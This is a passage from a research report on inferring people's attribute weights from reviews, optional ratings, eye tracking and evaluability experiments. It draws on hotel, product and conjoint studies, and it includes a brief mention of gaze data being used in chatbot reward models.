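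This is reasonable evidence that the weights partly reflect sensitivity to price. It doesn't show that their exact values are accurate, or that the weights for cleanliness or service are right, and it compares hotels rather than guests.

### From reviews to sales

Researchers can relate comments to what other people buy instead of to the stars reviewers give. In *Deriving the Pricing Power of Product Features by Mining Consumer Reviews*, Archak, Ghose and Ipeirotis (2011) used 15 months of Amazon data on digital cameras and camcorders. A working-paper version also covers handheld computers, for a total of 145 products.

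They paid online workers to pick out which features each review evaluated and in what words, and then used the 20 most common phrases for each type of product, such as "great design". Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so they used each product's sales rank. They controlled for price, average star rating, number of reviews, the product's age, the season and how often people searched for it on Google. In their model, a phrase affects sales as follows:

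effect of a phrase = weight of the feature × (quality the phrase implies − quality shoppers expected)

This is weight multiplied by deviation, as in the mention model, except that the deviation can be negative and it affects purchases instead of comments. Mild praise can therefore lower sales. Calling a camcorder's video quality "excellent" raised expected sales, while calling it "good" or even "great" lowered them, presumably because shoppers already expected very good video.

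The text contained information that the stars did not. For digital cameras, the model explained 23% of the variation in sales rank without the 20 phrases and 42% with them. It did almost as well on data held back for testing, though the same cameras could appear in both the training and test data.

Recovering the weights from these effects is harder because the data show only the product of weight and deviation. A small effect could mean that shoppers don't care about a feature or that they learned nothing new about it from the reviews. Archak and colleagues point out that one can separate the two by assuming that a word like "great" implies the same quality whatever feature it describes. This assumption is convenient but may not be true.

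Some results also look wrong. "Great" battery life and a "beautiful" display were associated with lower sales of handheld computers. One explanation is that reviewers who praised the display often also complained that the device was too big and heavy, in words too varied to reach the top 20. The complaint's effect on sales would then appear in the model as an effect of the praise.

Even accurate estimates would show how much weight shoppers, not reviewers, give each feature, and the model assumes that all shoppers have the same tastes. *Effects of Online Product Reviews on Attribute Preference Construction* (Liu and Karahanna, 2017) suggests that reviews can also change how much importance readers place on different attributes. If so, a feature could affect sales partly because reviewers kept mentioning it.

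### What a blank rating can mean

Optional ratings avoid the problem of interpreting words. The largest collection comes from Antognini and Faltings (2020), in *HotelRec*, who gathered 50 million TripAdvisor reviews from 2001 to 2019. Every reviewer had to give an overall rating, but could choose whether to rate up to eight aspects. In 71% of the reviews, they rated at least one. Among those reviews, the aspects had the following coverage:

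| Aspect | Reviews that rate it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Service | 99.3% | 4.29 |
| Cleanliness | 73.7% | 4.33 |
| Value | 73.6% | 4.12 |
| Location | 71.2% | 4.40 |
| Rooms | 70.9% | 4.12 |
| Sleep quality | 63.0% | 4.21 |
| Check-in | 2.7% | 4.00 |
| Business service | 1.7% | 3.65 |

These ratings are weak evidence that service matters most to guests and check-in hardly at all, because guests may not have been free to choose which aspects to rate. Of the reviews, 41% rate exactly three aspects and 45% rate exactly six, while very few rate two or four. Guests' interests alone are unlikely to produce that pattern. Antognini and Faltings suspect that TripAdvisor's form offered a fixed set of aspects, in which case many of the blanks are for aspects that the guest never had a chance to rate.

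They attribute the unusual averages for check-in and business service to the small number of ratings. However, 1.7% of 36 million reviews is still about 600,000 ratings, far too many for chance to explain the averages. These ratings may instead come from different years or different travellers than the rest. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026), which uses the same data, notes that ratings of these two aspects are negligible after 2014.

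Even when a form offers a rating for something, a blank can mean many things. A hotel guest may not have used the business centre, may not care about it, or may have found it as expected. On a site for rating employers, someone without children may be unable to judge parental leave. A patient rating a doctor may be unsure whether the treatment was good. Many people also get tired of filling in the form.

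Statisticians classify blanks by what makes them more likely. Data are *missing at random* if the chance of a blank depends only on things the analyst has recorded, such as the version of the form. They are *missing not at random* if the chance still depends on the missing value itself after accounting for everything recorded. If guests with dirty rooms are more likely to rate cleanliness than otherwise similar guests with clean ones, the missing ratings are missing not at random, and the average of the ratings given is too low.

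*Discordance Minimization-based Imputation Algorithms for Missing Values in Rating Data* (2023) warns that rating data easily violate the first condition, and gives a simple check using a second source of ratings. The check compares the second source's ratings of items the first source rated with its ratings of items the first source left blank. Hospitals with and without scores from HCAHPS, a survey of American patients, had similar ratings from another provider, Leapfrog. In data on elementary and high schools, missing values generally went with better ratings for Niche, a school-rating website. A clear difference suggests that the blanks are informative. Finding no difference is only mildly reassuring, since the two sources may measure different things.

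Even if the average of an optional rating is biased, the weight estimated from it may not be. Suppose an analyst estimates the weight of cleanliness by regressing overall ratings on cleanliness ratings, using only guests who gave both. If whether guests rate cleanliness depends only on how clean the room was, and the additive model holds, the estimated weight is still correct. But it is too high if guests who care more about cleanliness are more likely to rate it. Suppose half the guests give cleanliness a weight of 0.6 and rate it 80% of the time, while the other half give it 0.2 and rate it 40% of the time. The average weight is 0.40 across all guests, but 0.47 among those who rate cleanliness.

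### Modelling the choice to rate

A *selection model* deals with blanks by estimating the decision to rate and the rating together. The best-known version comes from the economist James Heckman. Applied to ratings of one hotel's cleanliness, it has two equations:

rating the guest would give = true average + u

the guest fills in the box if z + v is greater than 0

Here z reflects how likely guests are to fill in the box, while u and v are individual differences with bell-shaped distributions. The important number is the correlation between u and v, usually called ρ. If it is negative, guests who would give low ratings are more likely to respond. The average among those who respond is then:

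true average + ρ × (standard deviation of u) × (normal density at z / share of guests who respond)

With a standard deviation of one star and ρ = −0.5, the average is 0.40 stars too low if half the guests respond, but only 0.10 if 90% do. To estimate the model, the analyst finds the values that make the whole data set most probable. A filled-in box contributes the probability that the guest would respond and give that rating, and a blank contributes the probability that the guest would not respond. To estimate weights as well, the analyst can add an equation for the overall rating and let each dimension's weight affect whether guests rate it.

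A weakness of this approach is that nobody sees the missing ratings, so the estimate of ρ depends heavily on the assumed bell shape unless something affects whether people respond but not their opinions. A website could vary the form in this way by randomly showing some guests three boxes and others six. The analyst could then compare ratings from guests who were more and less likely to respond.

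Chakraborty, Kim and Sudhir (2019), in *Attribute Sentiment Scoring With Online Text Reviews*, apply similar reasoning to the text of restaurant reviews on Yelp. They model why different people write reviews and use the model to estimate how reviewers would have rated the attributes they didn't mention. The model filled these gaps better than other common methods. They report that correcting for reviewers' choice of topics had a significant effect on restaurants' scores, especially for attributes that reviewers often leave out.

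They also concluded that reviewers write to inform others and to vent or praise, "but not based on attribute importance", which directly contradicts the frequency assumption. This is some of the most relevant evidence on whether unprompted comments reveal weights, and it suggests they don't. But it comes from one kind of business and depends on the model being right about reviewers' motives.

Other researchers often remove missing ratings. *Multi-criteria Rating and Review based Recommendation Model* (2026) starts with eight TripAdvisor ratings, drops those missing in more than 75% of cases, and then removes the remaining missing data, leaving five ratings. *Learning What Evaluators Value* studies how people combine ratings into an overall score, and keeps only reviews with all six common ratings. Removing missing data makes it easier to estimate how much weight people give each rating, but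 it leaves out people who chose to skip a rating.

No published study seems to have tested whether the attributes people choose to rate carry more weight in their overall scores. The closest, *How does the number of attribute ratings affect a product's overall rating?* by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, combined data from online hotel reviews with a randomised experiment. People who rated more attributes tended to give higher and less extreme overall ratings. This finding concerns how many attributes people rate rather than which ones, but it's a warning that rating attributes can be linked to the overall score from which analysts derive weights.

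An analyst could use existing data to test directly whether cleanliness matters more to the guests who rate it. If it does, their overall scores should fall more sharply than other people's when a hotel is dirty. The analyst would have to estimate roughly how clean each hotel is from other guests' ratings, because guests who left the cleanliness rating blank have none of their own. The comparison would have to be between guests who saw the same form, and the result could still partly reflect who happened to get the worst rooms.

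### Who writes, and what prompts them

Even if every reviewer filled in every rating, the ratings would leave out the guests who didn't write a review. Suppose 100 of a hotel's 1,000 guests get a dirty room, and 30% of them write a review, compared with 5% of the others. That gives 30 reviews from guests with dirty rooms and 45 from everyone else, so 10% of the guests write 40% of the reviews. Cleanliness would often come up in the comments even if these guests cared about it no more than anyone else does.

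People who write often also count for more when mentions are counted across all reviews. In the TripAdvisor data, about 9% of reviewers wrote at least 42% of the reviews, and their priorities may differ from those of ordinary travellers. Antognini and Faltings found that 68% of reviewers had written only one review, which makes it impossible to estimate how often each of them mentions something.

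Reviewers also have different ideas of what a review is for. *Why and How Consumers Perform Online Reviewing Differently* (de Kerviler, Demangeot and Dolbec, 2025) uses reviews and interviews to identify three approaches: communal sharing, systemic evaluation and competitive punditry. Someone who takes the systemic approach may cover the room, the staff and the breakfast in every review. A mention from that person is weaker evidence of how much something matters to them than one from somebody who writes a single angry sentence about the shower.

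Another bias concerns basic requirements, such as clean sheets or a lock that works. Guests expect these things and rarely praise them, but they complain when they are missing. Weights inferred from reviews can show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues compared hotels costing over $800 with hotels costing under $100, taking the ten with the highest and the ten with the lowest overall ratings in each group. The table shows the average weights they inferred for five of the seven aspects, as rounded percentages:

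| Dimension | Cheap, lowest rated | Cheap, highest rated | Expensive, lowest rated | Expensive, highest rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness | 29% | 12% | 16% | 8% |
| Service | 5% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Location | 8% | 16% | 7% | 17% |
| Room | 12% | 13% | 16% | 10% |
| Value | 9% | 17% | 15% | 13% |

Among cheap hotels, cleanliness had two and a half times as much weight in bad hotels as in good ones. Among expensive hotels, it had twice as much weight in the bad ones. Service and location had more weight in the good hotels. Wang and colleagues reasonably interpret this as showing what drives high and low ratings, but people who stay in good hotels may still care about cleanliness.

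The method could also have produced much of this pattern. In the earlier example, it gave more weight to whatever the guest disliked when the overall rating was low, and to whatever the guest liked when the rating was high. Selecting the best and worst hotels makes this more likely, because average weights explain their overall ratings least well. To find out whether the weights really change, researchers would need the same people to review both clean and dirty hotels.

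Well-run hotels get few complaints about basic requirements, so it's safer to count praise and complaints separately, and to compare how often guests mention different dimensions on which the hotel has done equally badly.

Counting complaints is also harder than counting praise. Archak and colleagues noticed that satisfied customers use stock phrases, while dissatisfied ones describe in detail what went wrong, each in their own words, so a program that looks for common phrases will miss many of the failures that prompt people to write.

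Language models should be much better at this, because they can recognise that "grass looks like a big green mass" is a complaint about picture quality. But they still need rules for what counts as a mention. *Improving User Experience with Personalized Review Ranking and Summarization* (2026) uses a person's past reviews to infer which aspects they prefer. It converts sentences and aspect names into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then assigns each sentence to the closest aspect if their similarity is at least 0.30. Lower thresholds let in weak matches, while thresholds above 0.35 missed mentions in short reviews. A small change in the threshold can therefore change which aspects a user seems to care about.

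Better extraction can't recover what people never wrote. *Beyond a Single Story* (2026) looked for six aspects in TripAdvisor reviews and found that three of them appeared in fewer than half. One user reviewed the same hotel twice and gave it the same rating, but mentioned different aspects each time. To fill such gaps, the paper adds reviews by similar users, and as few as ten of them raise coverage above 80%. This may well improve recommendations, but the added mentions reflect what other people chose to write about, so they can't show what the original user would have left out.

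As of late 2026, no study seems to have used a language model to extract aspects from reviews and then compared the inferred weights with weights the same reviewers stated or with weights derived from their choices. A booking site could easily test the first comparison by asking a random sample of its reviewers to divide 100 points among six aspects, with a stated range for each, and checking whether the points match the weights inferred from their reviews.

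## Inferring weights from gaze and information search

A review shows which aspects of a hotel a guest wrote about, but not which ones the guest considered before booking. Someone who never mentions cleanliness may have checked every hotel's cleanliness score, or may never have noticed that the site gave one. Researchers can tell these cases apart by recording what people look at while they choose. Many have also hoped to use these recordings to infer how much weight people give each aspect, assuming that people look longest at what matters most to them.

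### Recording what people look at

The simplest tool is an *information board*, a grid with a column for each hotel and a row for each dimension. Every cell starts covered, and the person uncovers cells one at a time before choosing a hotel. The researcher records which cells the person opened, in what order and for how long. In one form of *mouse tracking*, a cell opens whenever the pointer is over it. Another form leaves everything visible and records the pointer's path as the person moves to click an option. The path tends to bend towards the rejected option when the choice is hard.

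Covering the cells makes looking more laborious, so people may skip things they would have glanced at on an ordinary page. Eye tracking avoids this problem. A typical tracker shines infrared light at the eyes, films the reflections from the cornea and calculates where on the screen the person is looking. Wedel, Pieters and van der Lans (2022), in *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*, explain that people see only about 1% of their field of vision sharply, so they move their eyes three to six times a second. Between these movements, the eyes rest for about 100 to 400 milliseconds. People take in detail only during these rests, which are called *fixations*.

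The researcher draws a box around each piece of information and counts the fixations inside it, adds up their durations, or notes whether there were any. The last measure identifies dimensions the person never looked at. A common tracker is accurate to about half a degree, or 6 millimetres on a screen 65 centimetres away, so it can assign a fixation to the wrong line when the text is small.

Layout also affects all of these measures. Selivanova and Krabbe (2018), in *Eye tracking to explore attendance in health-state descriptions*, had ten people in the Netherlands choose seven times between two descriptions of a person's health. Each description listed mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, always in that order. People looked longest at self-care and usual activities, and somewhat less at pain. They may have cared more about washing and dressing than about pain, but Selivanova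 and Krabbe point out that the two items people looked at longest were near the middle of the screen and had relatively long descriptions. With only ten people and a fixed order, the study can't separate these explanations.

### Why people might look at what they value

Wedel and colleagues see looking as a way to reduce uncertainty. On this view, a guest has little reason to check something unimportant or something they already know. Economists have developed the idea into theories of *rational inattention*, in which people direct their limited attention to where it will most improve their decisions.

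Xavier Gabaix's "sparse" model, published in 2014, is a relatively simple version. A person gives each dimension an amount of attention between 0 (assume the usual level) and 1 (take full account of the actual level). Ignoring a dimension leads to worse choices, and the expected loss grows with the square of weight times uncertainty. Paying attention has a cost, κ. If the cost is proportional to the amount of attention, the best amount is:

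attention = 1 − κ / (weight × uncertainty)²

If the formula gives a negative number, attention is zero. Here is an invented example with κ = 0.1, where uncertainty is the standard deviation of hotels' scores on a dimension:

| Dimension | Weight | Uncertainty | (Weight × uncertainty)² | Attention | Weight × attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
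| Location | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The guest gives cleanliness the most weight but never checks it, because all the hotels are about equally clean. The last column shows how strongly each dimension affects the guest's choices, which is what a derived weight would measure. If hotels varied as much in cleanliness as in staff, attention to cleanliness would rise to 0.90.

This is similar to the mention model, in which guests tend to comment on a dimension when weight times deviation is large. But people look before they know a hotel's level on a dimension and comment afterwards. A guest who is unsure about cleanliness should check it, even if it turns out to be as expected and gives them nothing to write about. Gaze could therefore reveal some weights that comments miss, provided the researcher knows how uncertain the person was.

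A second theory says that looking at an option makes people more likely to choose it. In the *attentional drift diffusion model*, which Krajbich, Armel and Rangel introduced in 2010, a person choosing between two options gradually accumulates evidence. The total starts at zero and moves up or down at each moment, depending on where the person is looking:

while looking at A: change = d × (value of A − θ × value of B) + noise

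while looking at B: change = d × (θ × value of A − value of B) + noise

The person chooses A if the total reaches an upper limit, and B if it reaches a lower one. d sets how fast the total changes, and θ multiplies the value of the option the person isn't looking at. If θ is 1, gaze makes no difference. Krajbich and colleagues estimated a θ of about 0.3 for choices between snacks, which means a snack counts for only about 30% of its value while the person is looking at the other one.

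Hotels A and B in the first table of this report have values of 8.5 and 6.8. If θ = 0.3, the evidence moves towards A at a rate of 8.5 − 0.3 × 6.8 = 6.46 while the guest looks at A, and towards B at a rate of 6.8 − 0.3 × 8.5 = 4.25 while the guest looks at B. A guest who happens to spend more than 60% of the time looking at B will tend to choose B, even though A is better.

The same discount can apply to dimensions. If a guest looks at a dimension for a share t of the time, its average effect on the choice is:

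effective weight = weight × (t + θ × (1 − t))

With θ = 0.3, a cleanliness weight of 0.5 has the effect of a weight of 0.19 if the guest spends 10% of the time looking at cleanliness, and 0.33 if the guest spends half the time on it. A large, bright cleanliness score could therefore raise the derived weight even if the guest cares no more about cleanliness in general.

Some evidence from the brain suggests that attention can work on single attributes. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) trained two monkeys to choose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the chance of receiving them, with coloured bars showing the level of each. They recorded 322 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, which is involved in such decisions. At any moment, 20 to 30% of the neurons responded to a single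 attribute, while only about 10% responded to a combined value for the chosen drink. When a monkey looked at the bar for one drink's sweetness, neurons tended to signal how sweet that drink was relative to the other. This result fits the idea that gaze affects the comparison of individual attributes, although the study used only two monkeys and two attributes, a very different situation from a person comparing hotels.

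The two theories are hard to tell apart just by watching people choose. Wedel and colleagues note that people look repeatedly at the option they end up choosing, possibly because they are forming a preference, checking their decision before acting on it, or coming to like the option because they are looking at it. A 2015 review by Krajbich and Smith reported that people are more likely to choose a food the longer they look at it, but that looking time doesn't correlate with how highly they rate the food. If so, gaze helps predict which food someone will pick but is a poor guide to how much they like it.

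### Whether drawing attention to something changes its weight

To find out whether attention affects choices, a researcher has to change what people look at and see whether their choices change. Two studies that did this with conjoint analysis, which estimates weights from judgments of hypothetical products, seem to disagree.

In *Eye tracking reveals processes that enable conjoint choices to become increasingly efficient*, Meißner, Musalem and Huber (2016) tracked people's eyes while they repeatedly chose between products shown side by side. People looked more at attractive products and important attributes, and this tendency grew with practice. They also looked more at the product in the middle, but this extra attention had little effect on whether they chose it. In one study, people chose the left, middle and right products about a third of the time each. Meißner and colleagues concluded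 that people's goals drive their choices and most of their gaze, while the layout affects gaze much more than choice.

In *The Effect of Salience on Valuation*, Weingarten and Hutchinson made one product attribute more salient. In their first experiment, 774 people said how much they would pay for 16 versions of a car, a phone plan or a Disney holiday. The versions varied on four attributes with two levels each, such as a car's fuel economy, sound system, safety rating and warranty. The first eight versions appeared in pairs. For half the participants, only the last attribute differed within each pair, and the instructions asked them to think about its value. For the others, two more attributes also differed, so the last one stood out less. Both groups saw the same eight versions, paired differently. Everyone then priced eight more versions one at a time.

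The table shows each attribute's estimated weight as a percentage of the product's average price. The order of the attributes varied between participants, so differences between rows don't simply reflect which attributes people valued more.

| Position in the list | First 8 products, last attribute salient | First 8 products, less salient | Next 8 products, last attribute salient | Next 8 products, less salient |
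|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.43 | 5.98 | 4.46 | 4.65 |
| Second | 4.50 | 4.81 | 3.82 | 4.18 |
| Third | 3.59 | 4.00 | 2.37 | 2.75 |
| Last | 6.61 | 3.94 | 5.57 | 3.88 |

Making the last attribute salient raised its share of the total weight from 21% to 33% for the first eight products. For the next eight, when the pairs were gone, its share was still 34%, compared with 25% in the other group. Position also mattered, since even among people whose last attribute was less salient, the first attribute on the list had about one and a half times the weight of the third.

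The instructions may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, so a second experiment with 1,238 people left them out. Making the last attribute salient still gave it a higher weight, at 5.49% against 4.50% and 4.10% in two comparison groups. For the next eight products, the difference in its weight was no longer significant by itself, although the last attribute still gained relative to the others. In a third experiment, Weingarten and Hutchinson warned some people not to be misled by the order of the attributes. The warning didn't significantly reduce the effect, but practice did. When 823 people priced 32 cars, with each of the 16 versions appearing twice, the effect had almost disappeared by the last eight cars.

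The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Meißner and colleagues studied the position of whole products. People look more at both the weaknesses and the strengths of a hotel in the middle of the screen, so there is no reason for any attribute's weight to change. Weingarten and Hutchinson made one attribute stand out across all the products. They also used fewer attributes and asked for prices instead of choices, and they point out these differences. Both studies suggest that practice helps people focus on what they care about, so weights inferred from someone's first few answers are probably the least reliable.

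This result still doesn't entirely fit the attentional drift diffusion model. If people heavily discount whatever they aren't looking at, they should choose the middle product more often, because they look at it more. They didn't, which suggests that the discount was weak for those choices or that the extra looks were too brief to matter.

Weingarten and Hutchinson's results also have an explanation that doesn't depend on attention. When two cars differ only in their warranty, it's easy to work out what the warranty is worth, and people may have put a higher price on it for that reason. The experiments didn't include eye tracking, so they can't show that people looked longer at the salient attribute.

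Other studies suggest that presentation can affect the weights a survey produces. *Tipping the scale* shows that stretching an attribute's scale, such as scoring cleanliness out of 100 instead of 10, can shift choices towards options that do well on it. This also changes the attribute's estimated importance, though the effect has limits. The formal model in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* implies that attention and salience can make an attribute's effect larger in a survey than in real life, reverse its direction, or change which attribute matters most. Similarly, a booking site that lists price first and cleanliness last may change the weights an analyst infers from people's bookings.

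### How closely gaze follows weights

Salience may change how much weight people give a dimension, but most studies also find that people look more at the dimensions they value. The relationship is often weak. *Using Eye-Tracking to Understand Decision-Making in Conjoint Experiments*, which studied students and local residents, found a positive correlation between the importance of attributes in people's choices and their importance as estimated from eye movements.

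Balcombe, Fraser and colleagues (2017), in *Examining the Relationship Between Visual Attention and Stated Preferences*, studied choices between meat products with country-of-origin labels. People who looked longer at an attribute tended to be willing to pay more for it, but only slightly. Balcombe and colleagues warn that an attribute that gets more attention than another isn't necessarily worth more, because it may be more eye-catching or take longer to read. They also warn that a person who looks at an attribute longer than someone else doesn't necessarily value it more, because people differ in how they look at things in general.

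These warnings would hold even if the correlation were stronger. Suppose every guest spends three seconds reading about location and one second on price, plus half a second for each 0.1 of weight. A guest who gives price a weight of 0.5 and location 0.2 would look at price for 3.5 seconds and location for 4. Across guests, gaze time on each dimension would correlate perfectly with its weight, but this guest would still look longer at location, which matters less to them. Correcting for this requires comparing each person's gaze with what is normal for that dimension and for that person, using data from many people and many choices.

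Incentives don't seem to make the link between attention and value much stronger. In *Investigating Consumer Preferences for Production Process Labeling Using Visual Attention Data*, Wei, Khachatryan and Rihn (2019) tracked the eyes of 53 people in Florida who bid real money for garden plants. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so people had good reason to bid what a plant was worth to them. Labels showed whether the grower had used neonicotinoids, insecticides that raise concerns about bees and other pollinators. People who looked at these labels first or last bid less, but Wei and colleagues concluded that the overall link may be weak. People who knew or did less about protecting pollinators also looked more at the plant as a whole, so gaze can reflect what people know as well as what they value.

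The link also seems to be stronger for some dimensions than others. Wei and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Krucien and colleagues in which changes in attention affected people's preferences more for attributes that were hard to process than for easy ones. A guest can take in a price at a glance but may need to study a cancellation policy, so a long look at the policy is probably better evidence of consideration, though it could also just mean the policy was confusing.

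Pizzo, Fosgaard and colleagues (2022), in *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making*, compared gaze with both derived and stated weights. They tracked the gaze of 26 science students and 18 professionals who rated 30 possible research collaborations, each described on 16 attributes, such as funding and the partner's reputation. The researchers used policy capturing to estimate which attributes affected each person's ratings. At the end, participants ranked the attributes by importance.

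People were less likely to skip attributes that had a significant effect on their ratings, and less likely to skip those they ranked highly. Both results support the idea that people look at what they value. The results would probably be clearer with better estimates, because 30 ratings are very few for estimating 16 weights, and many attributes that mattered must have failed to reach significance.

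Pizzo and colleagues also report that the rankings from ratings, gaze and people's own statements did not differ significantly. This is much weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because their main test checks only whether the average difference between two rankings differs from zero. Any two complete rankings of 16 attributes have the same average rank, 8.5, so the average difference is zero even if one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. A more informative graph in the paper shows that the derived and stated rankings tend to rise together, most clearly for the attributes people ranked highest.

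Experience affected where people looked more than it affected what they valued. Professionals spent less time than students reading the attribute descriptions and more time on the levels, though the evidence for the second difference was weaker. The relationship between derived and stated rankings looked similar in both groups. An analyst who compared raw gaze times might have wrongly concluded that the groups had different priorities.

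### Ignoring a dimension altogether

Gaze may be more useful for detecting when people ignore a dimension (attribute non-attendance). Distinguishing this from a low weight matters most for price, because researchers usually calculate willingness to pay by dividing a dimension's weight by the weight of one unit of price. If breakfast adds 0.6 to a hotel's value and each extra dollar takes away 0.03, breakfast is worth $20 to the guest. For guests who hardly noticed the price, the estimated weight of a dollar might be 0.003, and breakfast would appear to be worth $200.

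One way to find out what people ignored is to ask them after they choose, which gives *stated* non-attendance. This is easy to collect, but people may say they ignored something when in fact they considered it and gave it little weight.

A second way is to infer non-attendance from the choices themselves. The analyst assumes that people fall into several groups, some of which give certain dimensions a weight of exactly zero, and calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group. But a small weight and a zero weight produce very similar choices. Suppose someone chooses ten times between hotels that differ only in cleanliness, and picks the cleaner one five times. A guest who ignores cleanliness would pick it half the time on average, and a guest who cares slightly might pick it 60% of the time. The result is only 1.2 times as likely from the guest who ignores cleanliness, so it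 hardly helps to tell the two apart.

The third way is to see which attributes people ignored, but researchers define ignoring differently. Balcombe and colleagues count someone as attending to an attribute only if they look at it for every option, because otherwise they can't compare the levels. Selivanova and Krabbe instead count how often people look back at an attribute, and treat it as ignored if they never do. Someone who checks the price of just one hotel, but checks it twice, has ignored price under the first definition and attended to it under the second.

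In *Visual attention and attribute attendance in multi-attribute choice experiments*, Balcombe, Fraser and McSorley found substantial differences between the attributes people said they ignored and the ones they didn't look at. Most people looked at most attributes most of the time, and only a minority consistently failed to look at some. Many of those who said they ignored an attribute therefore probably meant that it didn't affect their decision, not that they hadn't looked at it. What people said and where they looked both helped to explain their choices, and each contained information the other lacked, so a good model should use both.

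If people hadn't looked at an attribute, the study's model could also reduce its weight for them by anything from nothing to the full amount, depending on how well each amount explained their choices. The study therefore didn't assume that the attribute was worthless to all of them. The penalty in the robotics study *Masked IRL* is similar.

There is good reason to be cautious about inferring weights from gaze. Van Loo and colleagues (2018) recorded whether people had looked at each attribute and tried setting an attribute's weight to zero for people who hadn't looked at it. Wei and colleagues report that this made no significant difference to estimates of willingness to pay. Van Loo and colleagues concluded from people's choices that they had considered some attributes they hadn't looked at.

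People can use information without looking straight at it. Perkins and Rich's monkeys often chose between drinks without looking directly at all four bars showing sweetness and probability, yet both attributes affected their choices. When one drink was better on both, the two monkeys looked at it first 76.5% and 68.5% of the time, so they must have judged the bars with peripheral vision. Bars are much easier to judge this way than text, so an eye tracker is more likely to miss a guest's use of a star symbol than of a cancellation policy.

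People can also rely on memory. Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *How information availability interacts with visual attention during judgment and decision tasks*, note that in natural settings people decide partly using information that isn't in front of them. A guest who has stayed with a hotel chain before may know how clean it is and not need to check. In Gabaix's model, that guest has little uncertainty about cleanliness and doesn't attend to it, however much it matters to them.

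In Pizzo and colleagues' study, people skipped about 2 of the 16 attribute descriptions in the first scenario and about 7 by the end. Memory probably explains part of this increase. The wording and position of the descriptions never changed, so people who remembered them could go straight to the levels, which did change. The number of levels they skipped rose only from about 6 to 8. Counting only the descriptions would therefore overestimate how much more selective people became.

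Given these problems, it makes sense to check gaze evidence of non-attendance against people's choices. Yegoryan, Guhl and Klapper (2020) combine the two in *Inferring attribute non-attendance using eye tracking in choice-based conjoint analysis*. If someone never looks at a hotel's price and price doesn't affect their choices, they very probably ignored it. If they never look but still reliably choose cheaper hotels, the tracker or the definition of looking is probably at fault.

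### What gaze and comments can each establish

Gaze can help explain why someone didn't mention an attribute, which comments alone can't do. Suppose two guests both book Hotel A and explain the choice by its location, without mentioning cleanliness. The first looked at every hotel's cleanliness score, and the second looked at none. The first guest's silence might mean that the scores were all acceptable. We can't infer from the second guest's silence how they would react to a dirty hotel, because they may have assumed that all the hotels were clean.

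A gaze recording also shows when people looked at something. If a guest praised the pool in a comment but looked at it only after choosing the hotel, the pool was probably not the reason for the choice. Gaze also doesn't depend on people's ability or willingness to explain themselves, so it can reveal that someone kept looking back at the price even if they would rather talk about the architecture.

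Gaze can't show whether a person likes what they see. A guest who looks at a price four times may think it's a bargain or far too high, while a comment usually makes this clear. An eye tracker also records only attention to what is on the screen. It won't reveal that the guest is worried about street noise if the website doesn't mention noise, or that the room smelled of smoke when they arrived. Researchers can learn these things only if guests are free to bring up topics the researchers didn't think of.

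Gaze can't establish that something influenced a decision, either. If people are like the British doctors in the prescribing study, the weights inferred from their gaze could match those inferred from their comments, and both could still differ from the weights behind their choices.

Researchers have also tried using gaze to predict which AI responses people will prefer. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, in *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024), added eye-movement data to a reward model, which scores chatbot answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. This made its predictions more accurate. However, the data came from models that predict how people read, not from the people who had judged the answers. Such data may show which words readers tend to dwell on, but they can't show that one user cares more about accuracy and another about brevity. For that, researchers would need to record each user's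 gaze and compare it with the same user's choices between answers that differ in accuracy and length.

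## Ease of judgment and other confounds

A hotel guest may say nothing about something important because they can't tell whether it was good or bad. Most people don't want to sleep in a hotel with poor fire safety, but few could say how safe their last hotel was, so they have little to write about it. Ease of judgment is therefore a *confound*, because it affects what people mention and an analyst can mistake its effect for the effect of how much people care about something.

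### How ease of judgment changes weights

Psychologists call ease of judgment *evaluability*. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary if they planned to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries, while others saw only one. These are the average prices they offered:

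| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| Students who saw both | $19 | $27 |

Hsee's explanation is that students who saw one dictionary didn't know whether 10,000 or 20,000 entries was a lot, but they knew a torn cover was bad. Students who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries. If the torn cover lowered the price by the same amount for both groups, the extra entries were worth $12 more to the students who could compare. The $4 gap in the first row could be due to chance, but the overall reversal was highly significant.

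To test this explanation, Hsee changed how easy an attribute was to judge. In an experiment with 202 students, one CD player held 5 discs and had sound distortion of 0.003%, while another held 20 discs and had distortion of 0.01%. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound. Some also learned that most players on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices:

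| | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| No range given, saw one player | $212 | $256 |
| No range given, saw both | $228 | $204 |
| Range given, saw one player | $222 | $177 |
| Range given, saw both | $222 | $186 |

When students each saw only one player and weren't told the range, they offered $44 more for the one that held more discs. When they were told the range, they offered $45 more for the one with better sound. The sentence giving the range reversed their apparent priorities, although it contained no information about how important sound quality is.

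Hsee also asked students how clear an idea they had of how good each figure was, from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea). The range raised the average for distortion from 1.98 to 2.53, while the average for capacity stayed at about 3.2. A question like this is a simple way to measure ease of judgment.

Making one attribute easier to judge can also reduce the influence of another. In another experiment, 98 students saw index numbers for the picture clarity and warranty of two televisions, without knowing what the numbers meant. They valued the television with the clearer picture more highly whether they saw one or both, though the difference was not significant among those who saw one. When Hsee explained that the warranty figure was a number of months, students who saw one television leaned towards the longer warranty, while those who saw both still preferred the clearer picture.

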